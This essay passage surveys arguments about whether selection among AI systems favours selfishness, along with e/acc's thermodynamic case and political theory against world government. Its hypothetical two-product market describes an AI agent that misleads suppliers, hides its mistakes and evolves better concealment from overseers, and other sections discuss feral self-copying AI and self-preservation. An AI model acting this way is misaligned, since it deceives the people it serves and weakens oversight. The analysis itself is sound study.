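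Boudry and Friederich say that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". An army that breeds AI systems for lethality controls their reproduction completely, but the systems are still dangerous. Domestication is also hard to define. In *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) object that domestic species arose from more varied relationships than human control, and that no existing definition consistently separates domestic populations from the rest. House cats are a familiar problem case because they mostly choose their own mates. So we can conclude little from calling AI domesticated until we know who selects the systems and for what.

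One objection is that an intelligent system could work out that its breeders want docility and fake it. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system with a selfish reason to fake docility is already selfish, so the objection cannot explain how selection made it selfish. For natural selection to be responsible, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without developers noticing and correcting it, and Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect this. Their reply covers only selfishness that arises through natural selection. They allow that deceptive AI could cause a catastrophe in some other way, and they set aside instrumental convergence, the argument that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources.

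### What buyers reward

If people do the selecting, the traits that spread depend on what people want and what they can observe. The economist Tyler Cowen argued this in a 2023 Marginal Revolution post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*. He asked why Hendrycks had put the probability of doom above 80% without a formal model, when biology and economics have so many. Cowen wanted any such model to include the fact that people reuse and recommend AI systems that please them, and that few employers want ruthless assistants. He also wanted it to include the fact that people can offer an AI a contract that rewards good work. In standard theory, an agent that is indifferent to risk may then serve its employer as well as possible, while one that dislikes risk will shirk somewhat. If an AI shirks altogether, people stop investing in it.

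*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (November 2026) uses a formal model of roughly this kind to examine when natural selection favours AI behaviour that benefits humans. The model does not assume that AI systems care about human welfare or choose to cooperate. Selection favours the behaviour that compounds fastest over the long run in a risky environment, which can be a mixture of serving people and serving oneself.

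A hypothetical example shows why a mixture can win. Suppose that in half of all periods, copies that serve people triple in number while copies that serve themselves halve, and that in the other periods the reverse happens. A lineage whose copies all behave the same way in every period grows by an average of about 22% a period, because it halves in every bad period. A lineage whose copies split evenly between the two behaviours grows by 75% every period. Selection in such a world would remove both purely selfish and purely helpful lineages.

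The model also includes a threshold called minimum targeting accuracy. Below it, natural selection does not favour any alignment, even when AI lineages cannot restore themselves. This partly supports Cowen, since selection can favour AI that benefits people, but only when targeting is accurate enough. In a market, targeting accuracy corresponds to how reliably buyers' money goes to the products that serve them.

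Boudry and Friederich cite aviation and nuclear power as evidence that markets can manage this. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers demand safety and a disaster can ruin a company. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, although critics had predicted that competition between operators would erode safety.

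Boudry and Friederich credit the safety of both industries to regulation and liability law as well as consumer preference, and Boudry attributes much of nuclear power's safety record to public fear of radiation. Plane crashes are also public, and investigators can usually trace their causes. AI systems have far more uses, and so more ways to fail, and even their makers understand them poorly. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge both differences but doubt that either would favour selfishness. They point out that farmers bred plants for millennia without knowing any genetics, though some of the potatoes they bred were poisonous.

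AI with exactly the traits buyers select for may also harm them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with Boudry and Friederich on domination. It argues that developers select AI for usefulness, which produces systems that flatter users instead of trying to control them. It also reports that chatbots have reinforced users' paranoid or suicidal thinking, and that some of those users have developed psychosis or killed themselves. Even a thoroughly domesticated AI can do this, because customers reward agreement, among other things.

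### Many breeders or an ecosystem

Müller and colleagues accept the difference between breeding and blind selection but doubt that it will last. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* answers their objections at length. *PNAS* published a condensed version, *Domesticated, not feral*, in July 2026, with a reply from Müller and colleagues.

Müller and colleagues object that the domestication comparison assumes central control over copying. Anyone can download an open-weight model, alter it and pass it on, so thousands of users, hobbyists and competitors decide what spreads. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry replies that farming was never centralised either. Thousands of people with different preferences produced the medieval crop varieties and the dog breeds, often without intending to. He argues that this diversity makes AI systems less likely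 to all converge on one dangerous type.

The reply works against the worry about convergence, but less well against the worry about a single dangerous type. One breeder's vicious dogs are still dangerous when a thousand other breeders raise gentle ones, and software spreads much faster than dogs do. Müller and colleagues also warn that platforms may select for engagement, criminals for offensive ability, and companies for speed to market. Boudry accepts this but compares it to tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be addictive, where the harm comes from human intentions rather than blind evolution. Someone worried about value erosion may care little about this difference, since people pursuing profit can breed away what they value.

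Boudry also rejects the warning by Müller and colleagues that breeding AI for intelligence will erode control. He notes that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. But a chess program acts only on a chessboard, whereas developers want AI agents that can write code, spend money and operate other computers. In their reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues argue that deception combined with such abilities gives a system leverage over people, which could help it acquire the means to replicate with variation. AI would then evolve as in an ecosystem rather than through breeding. They add that AI systems have already copied themselves without being explicitly told to.

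In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that deception requires an interest that the deceiver serves. A moth with misleading wing markings intends nothing, but its genes spread if the deception works. He sees no such feedback for a language model, because a deployed model's future spread does not depend on how well it deceives anyone. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier essay, where he argued that deception lowers a model's fitness because AI companies retrain deceptive models and select against the trait in later releases. If companies remove the deception they find, a model's success at deceiving them does affect which traits survive, and any undetected deceptive systems will survive along with the honest ones.

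### A market with two products

A hypothetical market shows how much the success of selfish AI depends on whether people notice its behavior. Two companies rent out AI agents that handle purchasing for other firms. One agent, Candid, follows the rules, reports its own mistakes and is worth $100 a month to each customer. The other, Sharp, is worth $110 because it misleads suppliers and hides its mistakes. In any month when a customer discovers this, the customer loses $50 in refunds and legal costs. Each month, the number of copies of each product grows in proportion to its average value after these losses.

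If *p* is the chance of discovery in a given month, Sharp has the advantage when

10 > 50p,

that is, when customers catch it less than 20% of the time. Suppose the two products start with equal shares. If customers catch Sharp in 40% of months, it is worth only $90 on average, and its share falls below 1% after 44 months. This is the outcome Boudry and Friederich expect. If customers catch it in only 5% of months, it is worth $107.50, and Candid's share falls below 1% after 64 months, as Hendrycks would predict. Nobody in either market wanted a dishonest agent for its own sake.

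The two outcomes can also follow one another. Suppose customers catch most copies of Sharp in 40% of months, but 1% of the copies are better at concealment and are caught in only 5%. At first Sharp declines, from half the market to about 11% after 28 months, and an observer would conclude that domestication is working. But the better concealers make up a growing share of the remaining copies, so Sharp recovers, and after 64 months it again has half the market. The early decline is weak evidence of where the market is heading, because customers were selecting for agents that looked honest.

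Boudry and Friederich would rightly object that this assumes customers and developers learn nothing in five years. If better testing raised the chance of catching the hidden copies above 20%, those copies would start to decline too. Heavier penalties would also work, but at a 5% chance of discovery, the loss to the customer would have to exceed $200 instead of $50. The domestication account therefore holds if the expected penalty (the chance of discovery multiplied by the penalty) exceeds the gain from misconduct even for the best-hidden variant on sale. Hendrycks's account holds if the expected penalty stays below that gain for some profitable variant.

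Consumer preference may not be enough to close this gap. If Sharp's misconduct hurts only suppliers, its customers have no selfish reason to stop renting it, and the penalty has to come from courts, regulators or the suppliers themselves. Misconduct can even spread without anyone intending it. When Pilgrim and colleagues charged agents for length, honest errors spread and accuracy collapsed. They note that inaccurate agents should do badly where customers check the work, but that in some fields nobody can or does check it.

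### When selection favours cooperation

The suppliers' best defence is to stop dealing with an agent that has cheated them. Hendrycks doubted that such reciprocity would restrain AI systems much more advanced than today's. A simple calculation shows the conditions it depends on.

Suppose that treating a supplier fairly costs an agent $1 and is worth $4 to the supplier, that the supplier returns the favour on the same terms, and that it never again helps an agent that has cheated it. Let *w* be the chance that the two will deal again. An agent that always cooperates gains $3 a deal, or 3 / (1 − w) in expectation over the whole relationship. One that cheats takes $4 once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation pays better when

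3 / (1 − w) > 4,

which means when *w* is above 25%. If half of all cheats go unrecognised, because the agent returns under a new name, for instance, the threshold rises to 40%. And if cheating pays off faster than a partner can respond, an agent may have made its fortune before any punishment arrives.

AI could weaken all of these conditions. An operator can start an agent for one task, delete it, and start another with a new identity. Registered identities and lasting reputations would restore some of the pressure to cooperate, and neither requires a single world authority. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), selection can also favour traits such as spite and aggression when systems succeed by outperforming one another, because each then gains from the others' losses. A buyer who pays for the work done selects for these traits less strongly than one who keeps only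 the top-ranked agent.

Even agents with no selfish traits can do damage together. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) imagine competing AI reservation systems that each try to secure tables for their users. The reservation systems learn to make phantom bookings, restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and hundreds of people go without dinner while tables stand empty, even though every system has done what its owner asked. Trivedi and colleagues blame AI development that treats the world as fixed, although people, institutions and other AI systems all adapt to whatever a company releases.

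They define cooperation as the process by which a society settles on good stable arrangements and avoids bad ones, and they allow that competition can be part of it. Their criticism therefore undermines the step from "people select obedient products" to "the market serves people", but it does not favour central control as such. They also observe that an AI system can change its policy in days, while an organisation would need months, and law and custom change more slowly still. In the two-product market, this gap would give Sharp longer to profit before the penalties took effect.

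### Which decentralists the argument supports

Boudry and Friederich's reassurance holds only while humans control how AI systems are copied. If AI systems reproduced without supervision and competed for computing power and money over many generations, they would expect the systems to become selfish and domineering and to resist being switched off, which they call a grave danger to human societies. They add that very intelligent systems might direct their own evolution, in which case it would not be blind. This is little reassurance for humans, because the systems' own aims would guide the process.

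Domesticated animals and plants escape human control often enough to raise the worry that AI systems could too. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how domesticated species turn feral, notes that many establish themselves in the wild even though breeding can leave them badly suited to it. Boudry thinks it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral through an accident or a malicious release, and that attempts to eradicate them would select for the hardiest. He expects an arms race rather than a catastrophe, because defenders have held off computer viruses for decades, parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and obedient AI systems could hunt the feral ones.

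Boudry's precedents of malware and parasites are weaker than they look. His paper with Friederich lists most computer viruses as marginal cases of evolution because they do not mutate, so the long stalemate with malware is little evidence about replicators that do. A parasite that kills every host dies too, but a feral AI needs people only as long as they have to supply its hardware and electricity. Boudry concedes that humans drove several large animal species to extinction, but argues that feral AI would face intelligent opponents. That argument depends on the defenders' AI being roughly as capable as the feral AI and staying loyal.

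Besides relying on the arms race, Boudry endorses the proposal by Müller and colleagues to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents. But he objects to their use of the precautionary principle, which he blames for needless deaths when governments suspended a COVID vaccine. He also disputes the claim that today's AI is close to escaping.

The domestication argument therefore defends competition between developers, and it can extend to open-weight models as long as a person decides what each copy does and whether to make another. It doesn't support decentralists who want AI systems to be free to copy themselves. Hanson's em lawyer decides for herself whether to accept an offer to be copied, so by Boudry and Friederich's test her lineage is already feral. Open-weight models are the hardest case, because anyone who downloads one can set it to copy itself and leave it unsupervised. A decentralist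 who relies on domestication has to explain who would stop that person, and a ban would have to apply to everyone with enough hardware to run the model.

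## The accelerationist argument from thermodynamics

Boudry and Friederich defend competition between AI developers as long as people keep deciding which systems to copy. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, drops that condition. Its supporters want AI development to be as fast and as free of central direction as possible, and some of its founders would accept a future in which machines carry on without humans. Supporters claim that physics supports their position.

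The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* traces the launch of the e/acc movement to a May 2022 tweet by the pseudonymous user Beff Jezos. Forbes later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes his taunt that rivals want to build an artificial god in the human image, while e/acc is building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us".

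### From energy to markets

Verdon set out the reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), which he wrote as Beff Jezos with another pseudonymous author, bayeslord. It uses two terms from physics. Free energy is energy that can still do work, like the energy in unburned petrol. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of a system look the same from outside, and it rises as free energy turns into waste heat. Physicists call that conversion dissipation. The argument has six steps:

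1. Matter with a supply of energy tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more energy and so that the new arrangement lasts and spreads. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation.
2. Futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy are therefore exponentially more likely.
3. Life copies itself because more organisms consume more energy, so evolution is a special case of the same principle.
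4. Intelligence is the same adaptation on a shorter timescale, since it helps organisms find patterns that lead to resources.
5. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and capitalism is a form of intelligence that gives resources to those most useful to civilisation.
6. People should therefore speed the process up and stop trying to steer it from above.

Only the last step is a claim about what people should do. England's physics is relevant to the first three steps at most, and the fifth depends on an analogy between organisms and companies.

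Verdon and bayeslord describe their aim as following the "will of the universe". They have no particular loyalty to biology. Most free energy lies beyond the solar system, so they expect intelligence to move into non-biological bodies to reach it. They add that humans would never have existed if every earlier species had feared its offshoots. Hanson also accepts strange descendants, but he argues from economics. Bostrom worries that competition could leave a world of unconscious workers. The *Notes* assert that such "zombie" intelligences would be at a thermodynamic or evolutionary disadvantage, but give no reason why consciousness would save energy.

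A footnote credits the view of capitalism as an intelligence to Nick Land, the British philosopher best known for popularising accelerationism. Land treats capitalism as an autonomous force that is remaking society, and he wants it to intensify. He has written of the human species disintegrating as AI improves and doesn't promise that humans will benefit, so evidence of value erosion would not count against his position. Land has expressed support for e/acc, but Verdon promises more than Land does, including longer lives, cheaper goods and the spread of consciousness through the universe. Verdon therefore needs a reason to expect that the process will produce these things.

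### What a copy costs in heat

England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, worked out how much heat a thing must release in order to copy itself. The derivation starts from the fact that the laws governing atoms work equally well forwards and backwards, so any process has some chance of running in reverse. Billiard balls slow down as friction warms the cloth. They could speed up again if the atoms in the cloth happened to return that heat at the right moment, but this is fantastically unlikely, and it becomes less likely the more heat the balls have given off. England extended this rule from single paths to whole categories, such as "one healthy bacterium" and "two healthy bacteria". He then applied it to a replicator:

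Q/T + ΔS ≥ ln(g/δ).

*Q* is the average heat the replicator releases into its surroundings while making one copy. *T* is the temperature of the surroundings, measured in units of energy so that *Q*/*T* is a plain number. *ΔS* is the change in entropy inside the system, which includes the replicator, the food and the waste. The growth rate *g* is the number of copies each replicator makes per unit of time. The decay rate *δ* is the rate at which a new copy turns back into exactly the ingredients it was made from, and ln is the natural logarithm. If copying is a thousand times faster than reversion, the left-hand side must be at least 6.9.

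England tested the bound on a small RNA molecule that doubles in an hour and takes about four years to fall apart. It must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and experiments suggest that it releases about 10. He also applied the bound to the bacterium *E. coli*, which divides every 20 minutes. Nobody can calculate the probability that a new cell turns back into food, so he used the probability that all 1.6 billion of the cell's peptide bonds (the links that hold proteins together) break by chance, which he was confident is higher. Each bond typically lasts about 600 years. This gave a minimum of about 42 units of *Q*/*T* per bond, ignoring a smaller contribution from *ΔS*. The measured figure is 220, less than six times the minimum. The 2012 draft of *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* put the ratio below three because it modeled the cell's disintegration differently.

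### What the bound leaves open

If two replicators have the same *δ* and *ΔS*, the one that releases more heat has a higher maximum growth rate. This consequence of the bound does sound like e/acc, but the replicator with the higher maximum may not actually grow faster. England wrote that, as far as thermodynamics is concerned, *E. coli* could perhaps grow dramatically faster while releasing the same heat, and that slow steps in its own chemistry probably hold it back. Suppose two data centres run the same AI model, and one uses old chips that need twice the electricity. That one releases twice the heat, but the inequality doesn't imply that its model will spread faster, and customers would probably prefer the cheaper data centre.

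The bound also restricts only the ratio of *g* to *δ*. Suppose one replicator makes two copies an hour and reverts at a rate of one an hour, while another makes 200 copies and reverts at a rate of 100. Both have a minimum dissipation of ln 2, or about 0.7, but the second has a net growth rate a hundred times higher. England concluded that a replicator can succeed by being simpler and wearing out sooner. If the RNA molecule were made of DNA, which is far more durable, its minimum dissipation would rise to 16 kilocalories per mole. The reaction supplies only about 10, so the molecule could not double in an hour by that route. The inequality has no term for intelligence or for anything that people value.

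Even this modest reading may go too far. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argued that no replicator can have both a fixed *g* and a fixed *δ* of the kind England defined. Copying and spontaneous assembly both turn the same ingredients into the same replicator, so thermodynamics requires the same ratio of forward to reverse reaction rates for both. If replicators mostly form by copying, they must mostly revert by the exact reverse of copying, in which one replicator helps turn another back into ingredients. That requires two replicators to meet, so each replicator's rate of reversion rises with the size of the population, and *δ* is not fixed.

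Real organisms usually decay differently, by dying and leaving waste. This process is separate from copying, and Kolchinsky found no general law that connects the two. About one *E. coli* cell in 2,000 dies per generation. With that figure as *δ*, the bound requires the bacterium to dissipate at least 7.6 units of free energy, but it actually dissipates about 330 billion. The cell gets more than 7.6 units from splitting a single molecule of ATP, its fuel.

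England's general method has held up better. Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, derived the relation behind the bound from different assumptions, obtained a similar relation that also holds for quantum systems, and judged the physical principles credible. Kolchinsky works within the same framework and disputes only its application to growth and decay. This defence supports England's work much more than e/acc's argument, because even a valid bound sets only a minimum on dissipation.

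### Whether dissipation picks the winner

The *Notes* rely more directly on England's later work on dissipative adaptation. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, finds no mistake in the derivation but objects to the conclusion accelerationists draw from it. England's formula compares how likely a system is to reach each of two states from the same starting point. A state is more likely if the system dissipates more work on the way there, but its likelihood also depends on how close the state is to thermal equilibrium, how easily the process could reverse, and how much dissipation varies between the possible paths. High dissipation therefore predicts the outcome only when these other factors are equal.

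In practice everything else is rarely equal. Mercury is smaller than Earth but closer to the Sun, so it receives roughly as much sunlight in total, and it turns that sunlight into heat without any life. A tree in a sealed plot dissipates about as much solar energy as bare soil would, so the energy flow does not explain why the tree is there. Predicting whether a planet will develop life still requires studying its chemistry. The formula also assumes that an outside force supplies energy, and as far as anyone knows no such force acts on the universe as a whole.

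One of the essay's objections is that if the universe had a will to maximise entropy, civilisation would be a poor way to carry it out. Black holes have so much entropy that throwing nutrients into one the mass of a star would produce more entropy than feeding the same nutrients to bacteria, however long the bacteria multiplied.

In a 2026 interview with the podcast Manifold, Verdon measured progress by how much free energy a civilisation captures to maintain itself and how long it lasts. This measure avoids the objection because matter that falls into a black hole maintains nothing. But England's results concern dissipation, and they do not show that civilisations which capture more energy are more likely to exist. Verdon also tied progress to a "generalized second law", a name that physicists have given to England's relation. According to *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022),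 some people consider such a law unnecessary because the ordinary second law already covers open systems once one counts the entropy flowing in and out.

### From "is" to "ought"

Even if the physics did favour growth, the sixth step would not follow, because facts about what tends to happen do not by themselves establish what anyone should do. Philosophers call this the is-ought problem and associate it with David Hume. In a comment on the *Notes*, a reader made the point with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer. The doctor tells her that the universe wills her death and describes how the nitrogen in her body will feed other living things. His advice would be terrible even if his chemistry were correct.

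*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* also points out that someone who falls out of an aeroplane cannot choose whether to obey gravity. If people can choose to slow AI down, the tendency towards growth is weak enough to resist, and they need some other reason to go along with it.

Verdon's best reply is that people have no real choice. He told Manifold that nobody has the power to stop progress, and that people can only avoid causing "unnecessary suffering on the way there". This would narrow the gap, since nobody has a duty to prevent the inevitable. But in the same interview he warned that "killing AI in the womb" would do enormous harm, and killing it would be impossible if nobody could stop progress. He can reconcile the two claims by saying that progress is inevitable only in the long run and that delaying it does harm. That position is reasonable, but it needs evidence of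 how much harm delays cause and prevent, which England's equations don't provide.

He also argues that energy capture is a better measure of progress than happiness, because physics can define energy but not suffering. But being easy to measure doesn't make something worth having. Bostrom's economy without conscious beings might capture more energy than any human civilisation, and by Verdon's measure it would then be more advanced.

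A more cautious accelerationist could drop the appeal to the universe's will and argue that people want health, knowledge and security, that all of these take energy, and that faster growth would supply more of it. This argument starts from an ordinary moral premise, so it avoids the is-ought problem. But its supporters can no longer appeal to the authority of physics, so they have to weigh growth against the risks like everyone else.

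### Trial and error without thermodynamics

The *Notes* also argue, without relying on England's work, that many people trying different things will find and correct mistakes better than a central planner can, because planners work from simple models of a chaotic system and information degrades as it passes up a hierarchy. Verdon and bayeslord argue that even total surveillance would not solve this, because officials would still have to reduce what they saw to terms a human can understand. If the people at the top are corrupt, the whole system fails. Friedrich Hayek had made a related argument about dispersed economic knowledge decades earlier.

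To support the value of variety, they cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more. Suppose half the firms in an industry grow at 10% a year and half at 20%. The average growth rate starts at 15% and initially rises by a quarter of a percentage point a year, as the faster firms become a larger share of the industry. If the two rates are 5% and 25%, the average also starts at 15% but initially rises by a full point a year. If every firm grows at 15%, selection doesn't change the average.

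However, fitness here only means growth. Fisher's theorem describes how fast selection works, but it doesn't guarantee that the result is good. Sharp, the dishonest purchasing agent in the two-product market, was the fitter product when customers rarely caught it, and more variety would have driven its honest rival out sooner.

Whether dispersed experiments are safer depends on what happens when one fails. Suppose ten laboratories each try a different method of making AI safe, and each method has an independent 30% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 97%, compared with 30% if an agency picks one method for everybody. But if each attempt also carries a 2% chance of an irreversible disaster, making ten attempts instead of one raises the chance of disaster from 2% to 18%. Trial and error works well when mistakes stay local and people survive to learn from them. Central control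 has a similar weakness, because a bad rule applies everywhere and the authority may have suppressed the alternatives that would have shown it was bad.

Decentralists can therefore accept this argument and reject the thermodynamics entirely. They would still need to show that the harm from failed AI experiments would stay local, even when the experiments are dangerous, or that an authority able to prevent them would make worse mistakes.

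### What the movement argues now

By the end of 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and the investor Garry Tan had added "e/acc" to their social media profiles. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, several prominent technology figures called for deregulation in terms similar to e/acc's. The thermodynamic argument has remained part of the movement's public case. Andreessen and Ellis (2025) discussed e/acc's "thermodynamic roots" in *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* and compared fears of AI with fears of nuclear power.

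In the Manifold interview, Verdon presented e/acc as a counterweight to people afraid of AI, who he thought were the only people the Bay Area had heard from. He said he now wanted a synthesis with them, and he accused them of trying to kill variance to feel in control. He also borrowed Land's idea of hyperstition, a belief that helps make itself true, and argued that people who dwell on AI disasters make them more likely. His example was research on dangerous viruses that ends in a laboratory leak. That example applies to people who build the dangerous thing to study it, but much less to people who want nobody to build it.

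His main practical concern is now the concentration of AI capability. He thinks a large gap in capability is the greatest danger, because a company or country far ahead of the others could predict and dominate them. He therefore wants AI to spread as widely as possible. He supports open-source release, though he calls it imperfect, and opposes any merger between governments and AI laboratories. None of this depends on entropy, so a person who rejected every step of the argument from England's physics to capitalism could still worry about a single dominant AI.

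Verdon said that current models have little or no interest in preserving themselves, since they start up, work from notes and shut down again. He said this could change, and warned that threats to bomb data centres might then provoke a conflict. Yet he also argues from physics that every system tends to maximise its persistence. If that is true of AI systems, their present indifference to survival is temporary and would likely end in a world full of competing AI systems.

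Verdon said that humans who stay as they are will gradually become less fit and die out, and that those who adapt quickly will stop resembling what they once were. Some may merge with machines, and some machines will have no connection to humans at all. He said he was at peace with all of these paths. An advocate of limits could accept all these predictions and still object, because Verdon is describing value erosion.

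## Political theory on the dangers of a world controller

Verdon fears that one company or country with far better AI than everyone else could dominate them. Several economists and legal scholars similarly fear any authority strong enough to stop AI evolution everywhere. It would have to know what runs on every powerful computer and be able to overrule every government. They think such a body would be more dangerous than the competition it suppressed, because nobody outside it could correct its mistakes. Most of them were writing about world government in general, so their arguments count against limits on AI only to the extent that those limits require something like a world state.

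### Why past tyrannies ended

Totalitarian regimes, which try to control every part of their subjects' lives, have so far been short-lived. In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) asked whether this was inherent in them or just luck. Extracts he posted on Econlib (2005) cover the main cases. Hitler's regime lasted less than thirteen years before it lost a world war. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party fell from power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives.

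Foreign rivals destroyed the first of these regimes, and the other two softened under new leaders. Caplan argued that these causes were connected. To last, a totalitarian state needs successors who believe in it as firmly as its founders did, and they are more likely to believe if they never encounter foreign ideas. But a state that isolates its future leaders falls dangerously behind its rivals, so it has to expose them to the outside world, and some lose faith. A world state would have no rivals to fall behind, so it could isolate its future leaders. Caplan concluded that the great political danger is movement towards world government, and that the great technological danger is anything that solves the problem of succession.

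AI might solve it, since a state could fill its offices with copies of a single loyal mind, as Shulman described. An authority that decides which AI systems people may copy would also control that technology, so it could escape both checks. One reader of Caplan's extracts objected that a world government would at least deprive a would-be dictator of his usual excuse, the foreign enemy. This is less reassuring for an authority over AI, which could always cite hidden developers and escaped programs as threats.

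On Econlib (2008), Caplan guessed that there is a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand. This figure includes futures in which no world government forms, so the risk if one does form must be higher. For example, if the chance of a world government forming in that period is 20%, the chance that it would lead to lasting totalitarian rule is 25%.

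### When nobody can leave

Ilya Somin, a law professor, opposes a world government for the same reason he favours open borders. People can choose the government they live under by moving to another country, whereas a single vote almost never changes an election. Somin (2017), in *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*, called such moves "foot voting". His later version for the Cato Institute argues that governments also compete for workers and investment, which limits their taxes and rewards good policies. Free countries also set an example, as the West did for Eastern Europe before communism fell there. Under a world government, people would have no other country to move to, and no other governments would exist to compete with it or set an example.

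Somin supposed that a democratic world government has a 1% chance of becoming a dictatorship each year. Over a century, that makes the risk of dictatorship about 63%. Somin put it at 37%, which is the chance that the government stays democratic (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), so his assumption supports a stronger conclusion than he drew.

A single country with the same annual risk would fall just as often, but it might recover sooner. Suppose that a country under dictatorship has a 4% chance each year of regaining democracy, helped by exiles, foreign pressure and its neighbours' example. Over the long run it spends

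0.01 / (0.01 + 0.04) = 20%

of its time under dictatorship. If a world dictatorship has only a 0.1% chance of ending each year, the share is 0.01 / 0.011, or about 91%. Somin's case therefore depends heavily on how much of a country's recovery comes from outside. Germany in 1945 is good evidence for him. The Soviet case is more mixed, because the regime's own failures also helped to end it.

Somin conceded that a world government might remove barriers to migration and that a federal constitution might restrain it. But he noted that central governments in the United States, Canada and Australia have gained power over time, often during crises. He guessed that even under a world government, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two would be far below 50%, but he thought the consequences bad enough that the risk still mattered. He argued that people who invoke the precautionary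 principle against environmental disasters should also apply it to political ones. One could make the same reply to Müller and colleagues, who used that principle to defend immediate regulation of evolvable AI.

An AI company can move abroad to escape a foolish rule or a wise one, so the freedom to leave protects both good and bad projects. An authority that wanted to stop AI evolution everywhere would have to remove this option. People could still emigrate, but they would find the same rules about AI wherever they went.

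### A world government that decays, or works too well

In *Beware Competent World Govt*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson listed the dangers that had worried him for years. A world government might decay, commit "civilizational suicide" or ban the colonisation of space. When a country's institutions decay, healthier neighbours can overtake it or take in its people, but a world government would have no neighbours to do this.

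The suicide argument depends on how long civilisation might last. Readers on Overcoming Bias debated Hanson's analogy of a person whose mood changes every month and who dies in any month when it turns suicidal. To live 83 years, that person must get through a thousand months without a suicidal mood. One reader applied the human suicide rate of about 13 per 100,000 a year to a world government. At that rate, the government would have a 98.7% chance of surviving a century but only a 26% chance of surviving 10,000 years. Others replied that governments change their minds more slowly than people do, that no suicidal cult has ever taken over a country, and that a world without rival armies would have fewer means of destroying itself.

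Whether many governments are safer than one depends on what each can destroy. Suppose there are ten, and each has an independent 1% chance per century of turning suicidal. If each can destroy only its own people, the chance that all ten turn suicidal in the same century is negligible. If any one of them can destroy everybody, the risk of extinction per century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, compared with 1% under a single government. Hanson's argument fits the first case and Bostrom's the second.

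An authority that wants to control AI evolution has a special motive to ban expansion to other stars. A message to the nearest star and back takes more than eight years. An AI lineage there that released a new version every day would go through about 3,000 generations before a response from Earth to the first one could arrive. A controller that could not trust its colonies to police themselves might therefore prefer not to have colonies.

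Hanson had taken some comfort from thinking that existing forms of government would manage a whole world so badly that a world government would probably not last long. But he has also invented futarchy, a form of government in which people vote on goals and betting markets predict which policies will achieve them. If futarchy works as well as he hopes, it could make a world government competent enough to last. Given the goals of preserving itself and pleasing its residents, such a government might suppress every rival and keep its residents comfortable while their culture drifted towards extinction.

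Hanson's *Dangers of Competent Governance* argues that weak governments left room for competition, which made societies adapt. Stronger governments could let a society function with less competition, so that it drifts further into dysfunction before anyone notices. Hanson expected some places to use strong government well and others badly, and thought this variety would be adaptive in the long run, whereas a single world government would allow only one trial. His objection will not persuade readers who dislike what adaptation does to values, since he wants to keep the same process that strips ems of their "frills".

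### The long reflection

Some philosophers have proposed that humanity should first make itself safe from extinction and then, before doing anything irreversible, pause to work out what is valuable. They call this pause the "long reflection". Toby Ord has suggested a pause of centuries or more, and William MacAskill perhaps a million years. Ord would delay steps such as genetically redesigning human biology until people were confident about where they were heading.

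In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, Hanson (2021) argued that preventing irreversible change for centuries would need far more control than supporters of a long reflection realise. Many people make small, similar choices about technology, family or work, and within a few decades these add up to changes that are extremely hard to undo. Preventing nuclear war or a pandemic means stopping a few exceptional events, but preventing these changes would mean supervising ordinary life everywhere. Hanson thought only a world government could do that.

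He also argued that the pause would influence the answer it was meant to find. People raised in a static society devoted to discussing values would grow used to it, and many would come to think it ideal. The philosophers would therefore have settled what is valuable partly by choosing the kind of society that raised the people judging it. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could veto the end, and the regime might continue forever even without a tyrant.

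A defender of the pause could permit every change that is reversible in principle and stop only the few that aren't, such as releasing self-copying machines into space. This would make the pause much less intrusive. But it is hard to decide which changes are irreversible, because almost any change short of extinction can be reversed with enough effort. Humanity also lived with little technological change for most of its history, so a slow society is possible, though nobody had to enforce it then.

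In a passage that Hanson reprinted on Overcoming Bias, Ord warns that a world state could increase existential risk through global totalitarianism, and he prefers the "bare minimum" of binding international constraints. Hanson replies that avoiding catastrophe requires much less constraint than holding a civilisation still. He also guessed that supporters of the long reflection do not talk enough to social scientists. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) takes up this complaint, with the long reflection as one of its two test cases.

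Hanson's objection to a pause of centuries also applies to any attempt to prevent value erosion permanently. Selection works through small, ordinary decisions, such as a customer choosing a cheaper agent or a developer reusing a successful model. Preventing all of them would be more like the pause Hanson opposed than like a ban on a few dangerous experiments.

### When weak government is the danger

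The best reason to accept such risks is that the alternative might be worse. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

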